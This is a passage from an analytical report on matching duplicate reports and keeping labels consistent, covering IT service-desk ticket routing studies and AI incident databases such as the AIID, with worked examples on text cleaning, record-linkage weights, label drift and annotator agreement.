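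Neither queue mainly handles reports of harm. In Chen and colleagues' closer study of severe incidents, 85.5% were slow or failing services or failed deployments. The other 14.5% involved invalid output, including low-quality answers and broken content filters, and are the most likely to resemble AI incidents. Few public documents describe how AI developers route a user's report of harm, such as a report that a chatbot encouraged self-harm. That report may need a safety team, a product team and a lawyer at the same time.

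An incident can also be marked "resolved" without anyone fixing its cause. Only 7.6% of the severe incidents ended with a code change, and 19.7% went away by themselves. In others, engineers advised customers to change their prompts. A router trained on these records would learn which team stopped the symptoms, which may not be the team that could prevent the next failure.

Internal routing can affect the legal deadlines. Suppose a serious report reaches a developer's general support desk and spends four days with each of three wrong teams. If the 15-day clock started when the first employee read it, only three days remain when the right team opens the report. A developer can reduce this risk with a rule that immediately sends any report of death, serious injury or stolen model weights to the legal and safety teams, regardless of the classifier's output, while staff keep looking for the technical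 owner.

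## Noisy text and different kinds of reporters

The three tickets about the full disk contain almost nothing except the problem, but most real tickets and articles contain more irrelevant text. If the employee had emailed ticket A, it might also have included a greeting, a signature and a copy of an older conversation, and a matching program would have compared that text too.

A signature can change the ranking. Suppose ticket A from the earlier TF-IDF example has a signature with ten words, such as the department's name and address, that each appear in 100 of the archive's 10,000 tickets. Each word gets a weight of 2, so together they add 40 to the ticket's sum of squared weights. A colleague in the same department sends a ticket about a jammed printer with the same signature. If the squared weights of the printer ticket's other words add up to 19, as ticket A's do, and the two tickets share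 no other words, the signature raises their similarity from 0 to 40 / 59, or 0.68. Ticket P, the password complaint, has no signature, so its similarity to ticket A falls from 0.59 to 0.34.

A legal notice at the bottom of every ticket does no harm here, because its weight is log(10,000 / 10,000), which is zero. Text causes trouble when it is common enough to connect unrelated tickets but rare enough to get a high weight. Embedding models don't apply this weighting, so even a notice on every ticket can outweigh a short message.

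### Cleaning a bank's tickets

In *Text Classification of Service Desk Tickets*, Zemp (2021) worked with 1,075,117 tickets from a private bank. The tickets contained 497,460 different words, more than ten times as many as a native English speaker knows. Employees wrote in at least five languages and used internal code names for software. Agents typed notes without a spell-checker while listening to callers, and pasted in error messages, account names and server names.

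Half of the tickets had 22 words or fewer. Some had only a placeholder such as "ticket opened", which Zemp suspected was there for reporting purposes. Others grew as support groups added what they had found. A classifier trained on these later notes could learn to rely on information that a new ticket won't have yet.

Zemp wanted to predict which of the bank's services a ticket was about, which determined the support group. He tried several ways of cleaning the text.

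| Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove very common English words, but keep "no", "not" and "nor" | Accuracy rose by 1–2 percentage points, except with transformer models such as BERT |
| Keep only tickets that software identified as English | Accuracy was about one point lower than with all languages |
| Remove frequent words such as "user", "client" and "password" | Worse |
| Correct the spelling automatically | Worse |

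The spell-checker changed "vdi" (virtual desktop infrastructure) to "di" and "cannot" to "cannon". Zemp also considered deleting numbers, since most were dates or account numbers. He kept them because Windows 10 tickets and Windows server tickets belonged to different teams, and only the number distinguished them.

Misra and colleagues found a similar problem at Accenture's clients. Many tickets had a one-line description, and some teams put code words between symbols such as "#*" and "*#". When two tickets differed only in the code word, the specialists considered them related but not duplicates. Removing the odd symbols and unknown words would have made these tickets look identical.

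Zemp's best models reached 92% accuracy, but some of the data cleaning made the test easier. The cleaning removed every ticket with ten words or fewer and services with too few tickets, which left 659,312 tickets, or 61% of the total. Removing some of the services was reasonable because they no longer existed. But a service desk can't discard a new ticket for being short, so accuracy in daily use would probably be lower.

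He also left out all tickets from monitoring systems because their titles and descriptions were so poor. iPACK, by contrast, depends on monitoring alerts. It needs only each alert's type, so a badly written alert can still be useful.

### Clutter in news articles

Text taken from web pages also contains clutter. Three of the 17 reports on the warehouse accident in the AI Incident Database open with the word "CLOSE", apparently the label of a button on a video player. In two of these, the caption of a photo from 2017 comes next, and two other reports open with a photo caption. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to remove advertisements, menus, cookie notices, repeated captions and unrelated links, and to check automatically fetched text against the source. They also tell editors not to rewrite the article itself.

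Even this cleaning needs judgement. The claim that the can "fell off a shelf" comes right after one of the "CLOSE" labels and seems to be a video caption. Deleting all captions would make the report easier to match, but it would also delete the only trace of an early account of the accident.

Rewritten stories are harder to spot. Becker's Hospital Review's *24 Amazon employees hospitalized after warehouse robot discharges bear repellent* retells an ABC News story. It quotes a township spokesperson's statement about "concentrated Capsaican", a misspelling of capsaicin. The same misspelling appears in the AIID record that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce. A shared misspelling like this is excellent evidence that two articles cover the same incident, because hardly any other article will contain it. But the two articles are probably repeating one statement, so they shouldn't count as independent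 confirmations.

The rewrite also dates the accident to 6 December, a day late, so a program that required identical dates would reject the match. Allowing a difference of up to three days would avoid this.

Articles also mention older events. One of the 17 reports mentions an earlier mishap at Amazon in its first sentence. If a program extracts every date and place from that article, it may attach the article to the wrong accident or merge the two accidents. Comparing the article passage by passage would help, since most passages are presumably about the new accident.

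### Twenty-four workers or 54?

The headline about 24 workers in hospital and the one about 54 treated are both correct, and they describe the same accident. But a program that extracts "number of people harmed" from each article gets 24 and 54, and might treat the articles as reports of two accidents.

The opening lines of the 17 reports show that such a disagreement means little. Nine give the number in hospital as 24, and two with identical text give "at least 17". The rest use other totals or vague words such as "dozens". Two of those totals, 25 and 55, seem to come from adding the worker in critical condition to the others.

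Seventeen reports form 136 pairs. The nine reports with 24 form 36 agreeing pairs and the identical texts form one more, so only 37 pairs, or 27%, agree on an exact number in hospital. In record linkage terms, m is 0.27. If reports of different incidents agree on this number 2% of the time (an invented figure), the weights are

agreement: log₂(0.27 / 0.02) = +3.8

disagreement: log₂(0.73 / 0.98) = −0.4

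In the earlier example, a different date subtracted 2.3 points and a different state subtracted 4.6. A different casualty figure should subtract almost nothing, even though matching figures are useful evidence for a match. One accident is too small a sample to estimate m reliably, but the pattern is probably common because early casualty figures often change.

A better program would record what each number counts. Reports of at least 17 people in hospital, 24 in hospital, 54 treated and "80 plus workers" facing possible long-term effects can all be true of one accident, but 17 deaths and 24 deaths can't both be final figures. Some headlines, such as *Robot Punctures Can Of Bear Repellent At Amazon Warehouse, Sickening Workers* (Wamsley, 2018), give no figure, and the program should treat the missing figure as evidence neither for nor against a match.

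### When people disagree about the AI

A dispute about whether AI was involved also shouldn't prevent two reports from being matched. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and in seven of them it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI. Two articles about such a case describe the same event even if one blames a chatbot and the other quotes a denial.

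The order of the steps therefore matters. If a program first discards every article that doesn't mention AI and then matches the rest, it loses the denials. Allmendinger and colleagues partly avoid this by first joining records that share an article or an AIID number, then checking the remaining records from the OECD's monitor for AI involvement. This method would keep a record about a can falling off a shelf if it shared an article with the AIID's entry, but otherwise the record would probably fail the check.

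### Who reports, and in what words

On a service desk, the people and machines that report a fault at least have the same employer or supplier. Those who describe an AI incident may be on opposite sides of a dispute. The warehouse accident produced several versions:

- Amazon confirmed that a "damaged aerosol can" had released fumes, as Fortune (2018) reported. The phrase includes neither a machine nor bear repellent.
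- The township's spokesperson told ABC News that an automated machine had accidentally punctured the can.
- Stuart Appelbaum, a union president, blamed "Amazon's automated robots" for putting people in "life-threatening danger". The quotation is from Christian, in *An Amazon Warehouse Robot Sprayed 24 Workers With Bear Repellent*, which itself refers to a "rogue bot".

Amazon had an interest in making the accident sound ordinary, and the union in connecting it with automation. Their phrases have as little in common as tickets A and C. A full news article often quotes both sides, so it contains both vocabularies and can link a company statement to a union statement, much as alerts link two unlike tickets in iPACK.

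| Reporter | Typical description | Effect on matching |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | What has stopped working on the screen | Usually names the program, but not the component that failed |
| Customer | The effect on their own business | One failure can produce unrelated complaints |
| Monitoring tool | A fixed template with measurements | Easy to match with other alerts, hard to match with people |
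| Journalist | People, place, company and consequences | Many useful details, mixed with background and copied text |
| Victim | The harm and what followed | Often can't identify the AI system |
| Litigant | Legal claims against named parties | Precise names, but often months or years after the event |
| Regulator | A possible breach of specific rules | One investigation may cover many events |
| Company | Cautious, general wording | May leave out the AI or the event itself |

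The gap is especially wide between employees and victims. An employee who reports that Outlook is stuck knows they are using Outlook. But Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. These people often can't know which product someone used against them. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use had no named provider or deployer, so a program can't compare those incidents by company.

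Lawsuits usually name the parties, but a database can still list the same dispute twice. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, checked 415 entries in a database of AI litigation and found four disputes that appeared twice. One defamation case against OpenAI had separate state and federal court entries. A Chinese copyright case appeared once as "Li v. Liu" and once with the parties' full names. Trout and colleagues standardised the case names, looked for entries with the same plaintiff and defendant, and then compared the facts. This works for counting lawsuits, but it would overcount incidents when two victims of the same event sued separately.

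Companies rarely report their own incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported only 33 of them there. Far more often, the filings gave a general warning, such as "AI algorithms may be flawed". That warning could apply to thousands of incidents, so it can't help match reports of the same event.

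### Languages and prominent companies

At Zemp's bank, the language of a ticket depended partly on how people contacted the service desk. Most tickets from Europe, the Middle East and Africa came in by phone, so an agent wrote them. Most tickets from Latin America came through a web form, where employees often wrote in their own language. A worldwide outage could therefore produce an agent's English summary in one region and an employee's Spanish complaint in another. A multilingual embedding model can compare the two if data cleaning hasn't removed the Spanish ticket.

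Missing languages are a bigger problem for AI incidents, because reports in those languages may never enter the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID and AIAAIC rely mainly on news and trade media. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented.

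This also affects matching accuracy. Suppose Google appears in one of every five incidents in a database. Two unrelated reports will then often agree on the company by chance, so a match on "Google" has a weight of at most log₂(5), or about 2.3. A match on a company that appears in one of every 1,000 incidents could have a weight of almost 10. Reports about small companies are therefore easier to match, but there are fewer of them.

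When an incident has only one report, editors also have no other version to check it against for mistakes. With 17 reports on the warehouse accident, an editor can work out how the figures 24 and 54 are related. If an accident in another country reached the database only through a short English rewrite with the wrong date, a later report in the local language, with the correct date and the original names, might get a separate record.

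Better matching can't find harms that nobody reports. Some harms have no event to report, and Li and colleagues give the example of artists whose work slowly loses value. Others may go unreported because someone has a reason to hide them, such as an employee's forbidden use of a chatbot.

### What the number of duplicates measures

When 40 employees report that Outlook is stuck, the service desk can reasonably guess that the outage is large. The Azure failure of July 2021, when tickets rose fourfold, is consistent with this reasoning. But that is one outage, and direct comparisons between the number of duplicate tickets and the number of people affected are hard to find.

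In principle,

expected tickets = people affected × share of them who report it

The share of affected people who report an outage can vary a great deal. If an outage affects 1,000 people at night and 2% of them report it, the service desk gets 20 tickets. If another affects 100 people during working hours and 40% report it, the desk gets 40. A recorded message telling callers about a known fault would also reduce the share. The number of duplicate tickets is therefore most useful for comparing similar outages, such as two failures of the same service at the same time of day.

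The number of news reports is an even weaker indication of how many people were harmed. One of the warehouse reports describes national outlets picking up the local story. Their articles increased the number of reports but not the number of victims. Journalists also have little reason to write about the hundredth court filing with invented citations, although it may harm the client as much as the first did.

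The number of incident records is also a poor measure of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework* counted conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who were seeking support. Two AIID records fully matched this description in 2024 and 12 did in 2025. A language model estimated that these records covered 2 such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 records described individual cases and three described safety tests, so nearly all of the estimated conversations must come from the other three, which were composite accounts. The number of records grew sixfold while the estimated number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold, mostly because one composite account was based on a figure OpenAI had published about its users.

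Another way to test the two readings is to see which counts grow as people use AI more. Trout and colleagues collected several:

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents with generative or frontier AI | 2023–2025 | About twofold |
| Business spending on access to frontier models | 2023–2025 | 25-fold |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold |
| Daily messages to ChatGPT | 2024–2025 | 5.8-fold |

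OpenAI's own figures grew almost as fast as use of its product. They include notices from outside the company, and Trout and colleagues point out that several users may report the same incident. The notices resemble tickets in this respect. The AIID's count grew much more slowly than use, as one would expect if the count depends on how many stories journalists write and editors process.

Other possible explanations are that AI systems have become safer per use and that OpenAI has become better at finding violations. Trout and colleagues mention two opposite biases in the AIID. More attention to AI produces more reports, while familiar failures stop being news. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. If so, a flat or slowly rising incident count is weak evidence that harm has stopped growing.

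Attention can also distort matching. Suppose a program scores each incident by its most similar report, and each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. The program then has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching a new report to an incident with one report, and about a 4% chance if the incident has 40. It would therefore assign some reports to famous incidents when they belong elsewhere. A stricter threshold for incidents with many reports, or the complete-link rule, would reduce this effect.

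A service desk can use duplicate tickets as an early sign of urgency. An incident database should instead record the number of people harmed in a separate field and show how many reports contain original reporting.

### One event in several databases

The same incident can also appear in several databases, sometimes deliberately. *The Agent Incident Registry* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds new classifications to AIID records. Adding the tracker's total to the AIID's would count those incidents twice.

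With the other databases, the overlap is partial and harder to find. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AIID with AIAAIC and found that their data fields differ. AIAAIC also accepts controversies that may not stem from a single event, such as a dispute over the data that Adobe used to train an image generator. One AIID record can cover hundreds of cases of the same harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework*. If another database has a separate record for each case, deduplication should link the AIID record to all of them, because merging them would erase the individual cases.

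Researchers have dealt with the overlap in different ways. *From Incidents to Insights* used only the AIID. Li and colleagues combined it with AIAAIC but left out the OECD's monitor, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Trout and colleagues didn't merge records across sources. They set each source's 2023 figure to 1, where it was available, and averaged the growth across sources. A lawsuit that is also an AIID incident then affects two of the averaged series, but it doesn't inflate a total. However, their method can't be used to count incidents.

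Allmendinger and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to combine all three. They used the AIID as of 1 September 2026 and the other two as of 8 September. They combined the records using shared links, dates, word similarity and a language model, which gave the 9,001 incidents described earlier. Of these, 2,230 involved a company that files reports with the US securities regulator, and 1,901 had the necessary filings both before and after the incident.

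The method guards against false merges, but its accuracy in grouping records is unknown. A human coder and the language model agreed closely on labels, such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm, for 100 incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Neither that test nor the paper's five robustness checks measured whether the records were in the right groups.

Some duplicates probably remain. The model compares two records from the AIID and AIAAIC only if they share a link or their TF-IDF similarity is at least 0.3. If one database summarises an event in the company's words and the other in the victim's, their similarity may fall below that threshold, and without a shared link the model won't compare them. The instruction to keep records separate when a match is uncertain leaves more duplicates.

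Duplicates affect the total more than they affect the paper's main finding, that half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk the company had never disclosed. Suppose 100 of the 1,901 were extra copies, all of incidents whose risk the company had disclosed. The undisclosed share would then be 950 of 1,801, or 53% instead of 50%, while the reported total would be too high by 100.

Missed matches do much more damage if someone uses the overlap to estimate how many incidents neither database has found. Epidemiologists do this with a method called capture–recapture. If one list has n₁ cases, another has n₂ and both share m, the estimated total is

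n₁ × n₂ / m

With 1,000 incidents in one database, 1,500 in the other and 500 in both, the estimate is 3,000. If the matching program misses 100 of the shared incidents, m falls to 400 and the estimate rises to 3,750. The number of known incidents is only 5% too high (2,100 instead of 2,000), but the estimated total is 25% too high. The formula also assumes that the two lists are independent. Databases that draw on the same newspapers share more incidents than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low. The two errors could partly cancel out, but not reliably.

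### Machine-written submissions

Duplicates can also come from people who have nothing to report. Li and colleagues describe several magazines that closed their online portals because their editors could no longer cope with the number of poor AI-generated submissions. They treat this as a new kind of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", and mention job application portals as another possible target. Reporting channels for AI incidents could face the same problem. People are probably more tempted to send such reports where a company pays for them, as many do for reports of software vulnerabilities.

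The AIID would have little capacity for so many submissions. It had received 5,866 by April 2026, or about three a day since it opened to the public, while one person with a script could send 100 a day. Anyone can submit to the AIID and AIAAIC, but editors at both review submissions before publishing them. The OECD's monitor did not accept open submissions when *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) described it. That protects it from invented complaints but not from machine-written news articles.

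Machine-written text can mislead a matching program in two ways. Someone could ask a chatbot for 20 versions of one complaint, with varied tone and minor details, and the program might count them as reports from 20 witnesses. Or 20 people with unrelated problems might all use the same chatbot to write their complaints, and the program could group them as one problem because the phrasing is similar. Removing stock phrases would help with the second case, but the first requires evidence from outside the text.

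The AIID already requires each submission to be based on a source document that an editor can open. A developer that receives complaints directly can also ask for a reference to the conversation. It can then check whether its logs contain that conversation, or whether 20 complaints refer to the same one, without judging the prose. But some genuine victims, such as the subject of a deepfake, can't provide a reference because they never used the system. A form that required one would reject their reports along with the spam.

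## Labels that change over time

A program that routes tickets learns from past answers, so it works only as long as those answers stay correct. Three things can change after training, and the company from the mail outage might see all of them in one year:

- The mix of cases changes. The company introduces a new program for video calls, and tickets about frozen cameras start to arrive. The archive has no examples of them.
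- The correct label for the same text changes. A cloud team takes over email from the mail server group, so "Outlook stuck on 'Trying to connect'" now belongs to the cloud team.
- The set of labels changes. Management renames desktop support "workplace services", and later splits it into a laptop team and a phone team.

Michailoudis, Diamantopoulos and colleagues call a change in the mix of issues "data drift" and a change in the correct label "concept drift" in *Towards Effective Issue Assignment using Online Machine Learning* (2025). In their example of concept drift, an expert developer retires but the program keeps assigning bugs to that person.

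Each change needs a different repair. The frozen cameras need new examples. A renamed team needs only a table matching the old name to the new one. A split needs human work, because the old label "desktop support" doesn't show whether a ticket was about a laptop or a phone. The takeover is the easiest to miss, because the archive contains thousands of consistent examples of an answer that is now wrong.

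### Testing on later tickets

*Automated Issue Assignment* (Aktas and Yilmaz, 2021) measured how quickly training data ages at Softtech, a software company owned by the Turkish bank IsBank. Softtech receives about 350 problem reports a day and sends each to one of roughly 50 development teams. The researchers trained a classifier on older reports and tested it on a later month, repeating this for every combination of months between January 2017 and January 2018.

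| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The month just before the test month | 73% (average) |
| One month, a year before the test month | 52% |
| All 12 months before the test month | 82% |

The last two figures come from a single test month, January 2018, because no other month had a full year of data before it. But accuracy at the ages in between also tended to fall as the training data got older. Part of the reason is that the set of teams changed. Of the 69 teams that received reports over the 13 months, only 57 appeared in January 2017, so a classifier trained on that month could not route reports to the other 12.

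The 82% shows that old reports were still useful alongside recent ones, so Softtech trains its system on reports from the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month.

A test that ignores dates can hide this ageing. Aktas and Yilmaz's classifier got 82% right on held-back reports from the same six months as its training data, and 80% right on reports from the following month. That loss is small, so a test without dates may be good enough for a system that the company retrains every month, but it is much less informative about a system that stays unchanged for a year. Mandal and colleagues tested their email router without separating old emails from new ones, so their 89–93% doesn't show how well it would do on next year's emails.

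People also need time to adjust. In 2017, IsBank moved part of its core banking system off mainframe computers, and three new teams took over the work of one old team. The help desk clerks, who still routed reports by hand, had been right 88.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 81.9% and took about two and a half months to recover. The change affected only 19% of reports, so if the clerks did as well as before on the rest, they routed about 52% of the affected reports correctly.

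### What retraining recovers

Michailoudis and colleagues had their program learn continuously. It received the issues of 12 open-source projects in the order people had submitted them, predicted the right developer for each one, and then learned from the correct answer. A second program, ADWIN, watched for drops in accuracy. It divides recent results into an older and a newer part and reports drift if

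|average of the older part − average of the newer part| ≥ threshold

Suppose the program got 70% of the older issues right and 50% of the newer ones. The difference of 0.20 exceeds a threshold of 0.15, so ADWIN detects drift and discards the older results. The program then replaces the worst five of its ten small classifiers. It also stops suggesting developers who haven't resolved any of the last 100 issues.

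The method replaces only half of the classifiers because starting from scratch caused a significant drop in accuracy each time. In one project, Datalab, two of the eight developers were active only in the first third of the period. The complete method recovered quickly from the first drift there and peaked slightly above 70%, while the simplest model, which had no drift detection, averaged less than 60%. But most of the improvement came from combining ten classifiers. Drift detection helped less, and in some projects hardly at all.

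Accuracy averaged 62% across the projects but was as low as 46% in the two with the most developers. Each developer in the test had at least 80 issues, so the results provide little evidence about newcomers. Zhao and colleagues list new teams and developers as a separate problem, because a program has no history from which to learn what they can do.

Softtech also built an alarm for falling accuracy. In the daily figures, it detected the drop after the mainframe move, the recovery in the clerks' accuracy, and the slight drop when software replaced the clerks. Such an alarm works because most tickets soon get a correct label. After the switch to software, Softtech closed a report in 2.6 days on average, so the company knew within days whether the program had chosen the right team.

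### The team that closed the ticket

Aktas and Yilmaz treated the team that closed a report as the correct answer and left out reports that were still open. This gives a large supply of labels at no extra cost, but the closing team isn't always the team that should have received the ticket first:

- A ticket may end with a senior support level after the first level has asked the customer for more information. Mandal and colleagues found that new tickets should still start at the default level, so they merged the labels of the different levels.
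- Some teams differ only in the region they serve. The label is correct, but nobody could predict it from the text. Mandal and colleagues merged these labels too and used the user's location to choose the region.
- A team may close a ticket that another team solved. In the mail outage, Outlook starts working again once the mail server group has freed some disk space. If ticket A is still with desktop support, an agent there may close it, and the archive will credit desktop support with the solution.
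- Teams may disagree. One Softtech employee complained of delays when a report reached the wrong team and the right one refused to take responsibility for it. The final label may then show which team gave in.

Automatic routing can make such errors last. If the program sends a ticket to the second-best team and that team solves it, the archive records the choice as correct, and the next version of the program learns to repeat it. A desk could check for this by asking an experienced dispatcher to label a few hundred tickets without seeing who closed them.

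### New words for old incidents

No team closes an AI incident the way one closes an IT ticket, so an editor has to decide on each label. The three kinds of change still occur. The mix of incidents has shifted towards deepfake scams and invented court citations, and in October 2026 the AIID's editors changed both the labels and the rules for using them.

The second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide, from that month, expands the vocabulary. The terms for systems now include "AI agent systems", "AI coding assistants" and "enterprise AI systems". The harmed interests that editors can list now include privacy, environmental quality, "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to know and check things) and "information integrity".

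The guide also allows the word "agent" only when the evidence shows that the system carried out several consequential steps using tools, permissions or delegated authority. A company's marketing isn't enough. An editor who had earlier accepted the company's word might have given the same article a different label. This kind of change in what a label means is concept drift, as when the cloud team took over email.

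Editors don't have to apply the new terms to old incidents. If they edit an old record for some other reason, they don't have to research which systems were involved. They should add missing system labels when the evidence is already clear, when the edit concerns that field, or as part of a planned review. This is reasonable for a database with two incident editors, but it leaves old and new records with different labels for the same things.

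New labels can affect matching. In the earlier record linkage example, a new report and an existing incident agreed on date, place and system, which gave an 89% probability of a match. Suppose the old record has the label "large language models" and the new report gets "AI coding assistants". A program that only checks whether the labels are identical counts this as a disagreement, and the probability falls to 18%. If the old record has no system label, the probability is 50%. If a label didn't exist when an editor last reviewed a record, the program should therefore treat it as missing from that record, not as a disagreement.

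### Merged companies and changing products

Counts can also change when editors merge duplicate names. Suppose the AIID has one entry for "Acme Robotics" with 12 incidents and another for "Acme Robotics Inc." with 5, and two incidents list both. After an editor merges the entries, the company's count rises from 12 to 15, although no new incidents have been added. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and advise them to record the date they downloaded the data.

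Editors have done this work by hand. In *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation*, Muzaffar, Reddy and Bazargun (2025), then students at George Washington University, tried to automate part of it. They converted the names of developers, deployers and alleged victims into embeddings, clustered them into 100 groups and labelled the groups by hand. They didn't measure how many names ended up in the right group. Running the method again on a larger database could also change existing labels, because old names could move into different groups.

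The opposite problem occurs when a name stays the same but the product changes. Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses figures from OpenAI and some simplifying assumptions to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in conversations about suicide or self-harm. The estimate is about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. An incident from March 2025 and one from November 2025 would both have the label "ChatGPT", but a safety researcher would want to treat them as incidents with different systems.

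### From "issues" to "hazards"

Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID would also align one of its basic categories, "issues", with the OECD's "hazards", which they expected to become the dominant term. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

If the AIID adopts only the new word, its counts don't need to change. But of the two databases, only the AIID counts near misses as incidents. If it also adopted the OECD's definition of an incident, its near misses would become hazards. For example, if it records 100 incidents a year and 15 are near misses, the annual total would fall to 85, and a reader who didn't know about the change could conclude that AI had become 15% safer.

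Detailed categories have a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a set of technology-based categories designed before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Adding new categories makes the labels useful again but breaks the comparison with earlier years.

### When annotators disagree

Labels can differ even when the vocabulary stays the same, because people read the same report differently. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

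kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people check 100 incidents for physical injury and agree on 90 of them. If each person answers "no" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is only about 0.44.

| Study | Task | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, Chen and colleagues | Symptoms, causes and fixes of cloud incidents | 0.89–0.93 |
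| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | Risk categories for 2,285 AI incidents | 0.74 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* | Whether an incident fits a question about chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* | Whether an incident fits a question about self-driving cars and injury or damage | 0.56 |

Annotators probably agreed most on the cloud incidents partly because they had the engineers' discussions of each fault, while the other studies relied mainly on news. Yan, Chen and colleagues also labelled in several rounds and reported the best result, so two people labelling for the first time would probably agree less.

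The 0.74 may also be too high. In RiskNet, a project by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, a language model suggested labels and two experts then reviewed them independently. If both experts tended to accept doubtful suggestions, they would agree without having reached the same judgement.

Paeth and colleagues report that repeated changes to the definitions and examples for a set of harm categories made annotators more consistent but didn't remove the differences between them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience. The categories came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Intangible harms are especially difficult to label, since it may be impossible to know whether one occurred.

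In another set of categories in the AIID, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". An annotator can record biased training data as a potential cause of a failure, and someone else can change the label to "known" if an investigation confirms it. This is more informative than forcing a choice, but when the database had more than 750 incidents, only 188 had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels. Sidhu and colleagues found that no set of categories covered the whole database in 2026 either. A trend among the labelled incidents may therefore reflect which ones annotators happened to label.

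### Language models as annotators

A language model can label every incident, including the old ones, under one set of instructions. In *A pragmatic classification framework*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. The average kappa was 0.81 for the chatbot question and 0.69 for self-driving cars. But only three or four people took part in each test, and one perfect match may mean a rater had seen the model's labels.

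The model also did worse than the overall scores suggest at judging whether a self-driving car incident involved the right kind of harm. On this question, people agreed with each other at 0.80 but with the model at only 0.51.

RiskNet's results vary even more by category. The model that labelled the whole collection matched the experts' choice among four risk levels in only 54% of test cases. It was right 94% of the time about whether the problem arose before or after the system's release. But its F1 for that category was only 0.34, probably because nearly all incidents have the same answer and the model rarely identified the exceptions.

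Having several models vote on each label reveals difficult cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope, and put incidents the models couldn't agree on in a separate group. Only 342 of the incidents came from AIAAIC and read like news, and the paper describes its measurements for the harms in them as weaker than those for security problems. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a label is right, because they can all make the same mistake.

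### How MIT checks its incident tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents and rate the severity of their harm in ten categories. According to MIT, the model's agreement with the consensus of human experts is "comparable" to the agreement between two independent experts. The tracker's page gives no figures for this agreement and refers to a forthcoming article.

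"Comparable" is hard to interpret without figures, because human agreement in the studies above ranges from 0.56 to 0.93. The comparison also favors the model. A consensus is usually more reliable than one expert, so each expert should agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague.

Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. Two of them agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of three experts is right 89.6% of the time, and a fourth expert would agree with that majority in about 74% of cases. A model that agreed with the majority in 68% of cases would meet MIT's standard, but it would be right only about 73% of the time, compared with 80% for an expert. A fairer test would compare how often the model agrees with the consensus and how often an expert who didn't help form it does.

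MIT also uses spot-checks to find wrong labels and improve the classifier. The incidents used for this can't also serve as an independent test of the classifier. MIT expects some labels to be wrong and advises users to treat trends as indicative and check them through further analysis.

### A rising line with no rise in incidents

A new label can create a false trend. Suppose coding assistants cause ten incidents in every quarter of 2026, and the AIID introduces the label "AI coding assistants" on 1 October. Editors apply it to all new incidents, but add it to old ones only when they are editing the record for another reason. They add it more often to recent incidents, because these still attract new reports.

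| Quarter of 2026 | Actual incidents | Incidents with the label at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10 | 2 |
| April–June | 10 | 3 |
| July–September | 10 | 4 |
| October–December | 10 | 10 |

A chart of the labels shows a fivefold increase over the year, and most of it comes in the quarter when the vocabulary changed.

An improved classifier can have a similar effect. Suppose a database adds 200 incidents a year and 20 of them are fraud. The old classifier finds 60% of the fraud cases and mislabels 2% of the other incidents as fraud, so it reports an average of 15.6 cases (12 + 3.6). The next year, a new version finds 90% but mislabels 5% of the others, so it reports 27 (18 + 9). Fraud seems to have risen by 73%, although the real number is still 20.

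*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that trends can be more reliable than totals because comparing two periods cancels out stable biases. But this requires measuring both periods the same way, and in these examples the method changed.

### Keeping old and new labels comparable

The simplest protection is to run the new classifier on the old incidents too. Both years then have the same kinds of errors, and the false increase in fraud disappears. This doesn't work for labels that people assign by hand, unless they have time to relabel the old records.

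A smaller job is to relabel a random sample from each period under one set of rules, preferably without showing the annotators the dates or the existing labels. The sample gives estimates of s, the share of real cases that get the label, and f, the share of other cases that get it by mistake. A researcher can then correct the count:

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

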